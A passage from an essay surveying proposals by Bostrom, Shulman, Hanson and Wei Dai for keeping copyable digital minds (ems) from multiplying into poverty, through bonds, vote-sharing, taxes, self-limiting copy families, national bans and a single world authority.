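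Bostrom also doubted that property rights would be enough to protect minds that care about more than growth. Stronger competitors might rob such minds or lobby for laws in their own favour. Property rights also cover only what somebody already owns, and most resources in space have no owner, so the fastest-growing families could claim them first.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest stricter versions of the rule. They imagine a machine that could make people a baby from garden waste every few minutes, and expect that societies would soon limit how often anyone used it. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or obtain one of a fixed number of permits. If each copy's bond had to provide 0.2 units a year, the growing family in the example could have only five members. Officials would need to check each copy only once, when its maker started it.

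Falling wages could make such bonds hard to set. When contract lawyers earn 65 a year, as they did before the willing upload entered their trade, a new copy seems able to support itself, so its maker might have to post only a small bond. If many others also make copies and the wage drops to 15, all of those bonds will be too small.

Adequate bonds would keep the typical mind well above subsistence. But a family with ten times the income could afford ten times as many members, so copying would still rise with wealth, whereas human births fell as societies grew richer.

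### Votes for copies

These rules would also need continued support from voters. In the example, the growing family has 101 of the 200 votes, enough to tax the other 99 minds and divide the money equally, which would restore the common pool.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* observed that many people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. A society can hardly keep all three once a mind can pay for copies of itself that can vote.

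Hanson's *Em Redistribution* predicts that transfers based on individual income would mostly go to the largest copy families, because their members earn the least. Governments have almost never taken from families with many descendants to give to families with few, and Hanson sees little reason to expect em governments to start.

Shulman and Bostrom propose that a mind might have to share its voting power with its copies. They acknowledge that limits on reproduction would violate a principle of liberty if governments imposed them on people today. But they think such limits may be fair to digital minds if we would accept the same limits for humans who could copy themselves.

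A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* went further and suggested treating a mind and all its copies as a single "citizen unit". Each unit would get the same number of votes and the same basic income whether it contained one mind or a billion, and would have to support its own members.

But some members would want to leave. A copy that has lived for a century may have little in common with its original. Another commenter asked when such a copy would become a separate person whom the unit had no right to delete. The first commenter suggested a yearly quota of new units, set by economic growth. If there were a million units and the economy grew by 3 percent, 30,000 could split off in a year without lowering the average unit's income. Members who missed the quota could run very slowly until a place opened.

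A critic replied that the largest units would still contain most of the minds, so most minds could still be poor. The critic added that the less productive units would need indefinite protection from the more productive ones, and doubted that anyone knew how to provide it without a single power in charge.

### Families that limit their own numbers

A copy family might restrain itself without any law, because extra copies can lower its total income. In the contract lawyer example, a family that has taken over the trade does best with about 1,540 lawyers and a wage just under 65. Hanson suggested that some families might centralize decisions about copying, so that members could no longer copy themselves. In others, informal customs might be enough to limit copying.

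Each member would be tempted to cheat by making another copy. One more lawyer lowers everyone's wage by about 0.04, but the new copy earns 65, spends 5 on hardware and can live on another 10, so it can pay its maker 50 a year. The family as a whole loses 5, the cost of another computer. The family would have to keep watching its members for as long as the wage stayed high, and a rival family willing to work for less could still take over the trade.

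Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that some families could prevent cheating without the courts. A superorganism, in Shulman's sense, is a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The group tests one member's loyalty thoroughly and saves its state. It then runs copies from the saved state for a short time, deletes them and starts fresh ones, so no copy lives long enough to develop aims of its own. Such a group could hold its numbers at the most profitable level and spend the profits on improving its workers.

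Some minds might accept these terms. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. But the question was about a single successor, whereas a member of a superorganism would have to give up its life for copies that branched off before it.

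*Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply, points out that evolution and human organizations have achieved close agreement on values within a body or a team, but much less within a species or a nation. Finding and removing disagreements might take a lot of resources. Constant resets would also discard what copies learn in different jobs, and the version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thinks property rights and contracts could achieve most of the same gains with fewer resources, but he grants that workers copied from one highly trained em would find it somewhat easier to agree.

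That concession covers the contract lawyers, who all do much the same work, so a family might well manage to limit its numbers within one trade. Limiting the whole population would require every capable family to join the agreement, which a government might treat as an illegal cartel.

The members of a superorganism would not necessarily be rich, even if there were few of them. If it deleted its lawyers every evening, they would have little chance to enjoy the 60 left after hardware costs. Some commenters on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* suggested counting such a group as one wealthy individual, just as we count a person rather than the person's cells. Hanson answered, "However you group or divide very poor folk, they remain very poor."

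### Taxes on copies

Hanson thought that if voters demanded action, politicians would do better to tax uploads and copies than to forbid them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. The table shows the effect of a yearly tax on each contract lawyer if the willing upload's copies still worked for 10 above their costs.

| Tax per lawyer | Wage | Number of lawyers | Left for each lawyer | Total tax |
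|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6,670 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 35 | 2,860 | 10 | 57,100 |
| 50 | 65 | 1,540 | 10 | 76,900 |

A tax of 50 brings the number of lawyers back to what it was before the willing upload arrived, but it makes none of them richer. The copies still compete until each has only 10 left after tax, and the money goes to whoever receives the tax. Hanson acknowledged in a footnote that if one counts each upload separately, the poor would be paying the relatively rich. But returning the money equally to every lawyer would undo the tax, since each new copy would bring in a refund as large as its tax bill.

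A tax per mind can make the typical mind richer in another way, because it favours minds that do more work. Suppose a second upload does twice as much work as the willing one but insists on 60 a year above its costs. Without a tax, it has to charge 32.50 for an ordinary lawyer's worth of work, and the willing upload undercuts it at 15. With a tax of 50, it charges 57.50 and the willing upload has to charge 65. The trade ends up with about 870 copies of the second upload, each with 60 left after tax and hardware. This lasts until someone finds an upload that does as much work and accepts less.

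Tax collectors would have to find every copy every year, and a higher tax would make copies more profitable to hide. Hanson's *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* raises a similar objection to any rule that holds wages up, since high wages make it more profitable to enslave copies on hidden computers. The post quotes the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom, which developed mainly in the sixteenth century, when newly opened land made workers scarce. Without serfdom, that scarcity would have raised their wages.

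Hanson thought that finding such slaves might require constant inspection of anything that could contain a computer, and he preferred to let wages fall until slavery was barely profitable. This would weaken the thieves' motive, but only by making free minds nearly as poor as slaves. A society that wanted its minds to live well would still have a reason to pay for the inspections.

Hanson also warned against especially heavy taxes on uploads, because groups that a society sets apart are more likely to rebel. Even a tax that everyone accepted would not change the desire for copies, so if a later government repealed it, the number of lawyers would rise back to 6,670.

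### Countries that ban copying and countries that do not

A country that bans copying has to find hidden copies at home and cope with neighbours that allow it. Hanson expected that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would eventually permit uploads, so bans elsewhere would only delay the change. The delay could make matters worse, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime and the change would then be more sudden. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

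Uploads could also escape a ban on copying by emigrating over an ordinary data line. The minds that most wanted copies would probably leave first, so the ban would become easier to enforce at home while they made copies abroad.

Suppose two economies start out equal, and the one that allows copying grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 10 percent. The first is about five times as large after ten years and 28 times as large after twenty. Shulman considered doubling times of a few weeks possible, in which case one country without a ban could quickly gain more economic and military power than all the others. Bostrom added that countries with limits might abandon them as soon as they could see they would fall behind.

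Falling behind could be dangerous. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants in retaliation. Minds that care about their own survival would not attack, but a superorganism might, because it could replace its dead with new copies after seizing the enemy's resources.

Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists "strong security" as a possible escape. If defence is much easier than attack, or if countries can deter each other as nuclear powers do, one country can limit its population and keep out invaders and migrants even if its neighbours grow enormous. It would need that protection for as long as it had such neighbours. Hanson replied that this might keep incomes high in the countries with limits but would not ensure a high median income worldwide. Dai answered that it could if something else led most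 countries to adopt limits, because they would no longer need every other country to agree.

Countries could also sign a treaty and inspect one another. Human inspectors might bring home military secrets, so Shulman suggests joint teams of emulations, with members copied from each government's trusted staff. A team would work inside software that every side could examine and would send only short, public messages. Its operators would regularly return it to an earlier saved state, erasing anything it had learned. Each member could independently alert the world to a violation.

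Inspectors like these might make a limit on copying easier to enforce than any current arms treaty. But a government could also assign a loyal copy to watch each resident, and Shulman warns that this could create a permanent totalitarian state.

### Bostrom's single world authority

Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control how such minds evolve. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It must be able to stop any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone helped to enforce. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form.

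Bostrom's main concern in the 2004 paper was that minds devoted entirely to growth might replace minds that make time for friendship, art and play. He claimed only that nobody could be confident this wouldn't happen. A country could tax the minds devoted to growth and subsidize the others, but it would become less productive, and countries without such policies would outgrow it. Selection would then act on countries instead of individual minds. A singleton would have no rivals to outgrow it, so it could keep these policies despite being less productive.

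Bostrom also considered preventing minds devoted to growth from appearing. But even exact copies change as they learn and mix with others, so a society might have to forbid experiments and never change. In any case, some people alive today would copy themselves freely if they could, and Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

Shulman and Bostrom later suggested a related approach that does not require removing anyone. People could create a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the rules, including when they design their successors. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer the minds' consent this way, since many people would object if parents genetically engineered their children's dispositions. People would also have to create these minds early, before families of willing copiers became the majority.

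One commenter on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* compared a society that limits copying to a human body. Most cells can divide, but signals normally stop them, and the immune system kills most of those that keep dividing anyway. The commenter hoped that a global society could likewise add new controls faster than its members found ways around them. But some cancers escape the body's controls even within a human lifetime, and a singleton would have to limit its population for as long as copyable minds existed.

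It would also have to control colonists many light years away. Bostrom proposed that it build a basic desire to obey its laws into every colonist. One law would require colonists to give their descendants the same desire, with stricter checks as technology improved, so that the probability of defection would approach zero.

The probability that a colony defects would have to fall quickly with each generation. If it stayed at one in a thousand, a single line of colonies would almost certainly break away within 10,000 generations. If it started there and halved with each generation, the line's total risk would stay below 0.2 percent. But across a thousand independent lines, the chance of at least one defection would still be about 86 percent, and a single colony of willing copiers could grow without limit wherever it was out of reach. Bostrom noted that a singleton could wait to settle space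 until it had reliable means of control.

The singleton itself might turn out badly. Bostrom points out that when one country adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. Nobody could do any of this under a singleton, and with good enough surveillance and mind control it might last forever. Power over copying would add to the danger, since a regime that decided who could make copies could fill the population with its supporters.

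How much of this risk is worth accepting depends on how bad unlimited copying would be. Hanson expects most poor ems to be glad they exist, so he has less reason than Bostrom to want a world authority to prevent them. If a singleton capped the population, it might keep the typical mind rich, but this would resemble China's one-child policy more than the fall in births that began in France. Minds might come to prefer having few copies after living under the cap for long enough, and only then could the singleton safely lift it.

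### Four scenarios without a world authority

Besides a singleton and strong security, Dai lists four ways to avoid a Malthusian future. One depends on countries needing the right balance of people and machines. A country that spends too much on raising people falls behind, so competition gives it a reason to limit its population. Hanson replied that Dai should learn more about growth theory. For copyable minds, at least, the right balance would not mean high wages. In Hanson's model of a machine economy, investors perfectly balance spending on minds and on ordinary computers, and a mind still earns only the cost of its hardware.

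The economy might instead grow without limit. Dai recalled that Hanson had once known of no law that limits the economic value of an atom, but Hanson now thinks we know enough physics to estimate such limits. Settling space would not remove them. Even at the speed of light, the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time, so its growth rate falls to about 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. A population that kept growing by 1 percent a year would eventually outgrow it.

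Dai also listed disease, war and other disasters, which would keep numbers down by deleting minds. They would have to happen often, because a family that doubled every month could lose 99.9 percent of its members and recover in ten months if its computers survived.

Dai's remaining scenario, "selfish memes", is the closest to a demographic transition because minds would come to want fewer copies. Ideas that persuade people to put their effort into spreading ideas instead of having children might become increasingly common. Commenters also suggested entertainment so absorbing that few people would bother with children, birth control that works until someone turns it off, and tax incentives for small families. That kind of birth control would change little for minds that already have to act to make a copy.

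Hardin's objection to appeals to conscience applies here too. One commenter pointed to the Amish and other Anabaptists, who have resisted television and shopping malls. Dai wondered whether a few rich altruists could keep inventing new temptations faster than people evolved to resist them. That would be harder with copyable minds, because if a single willing copier were immune to a new temptation, all its copies would be immune too.
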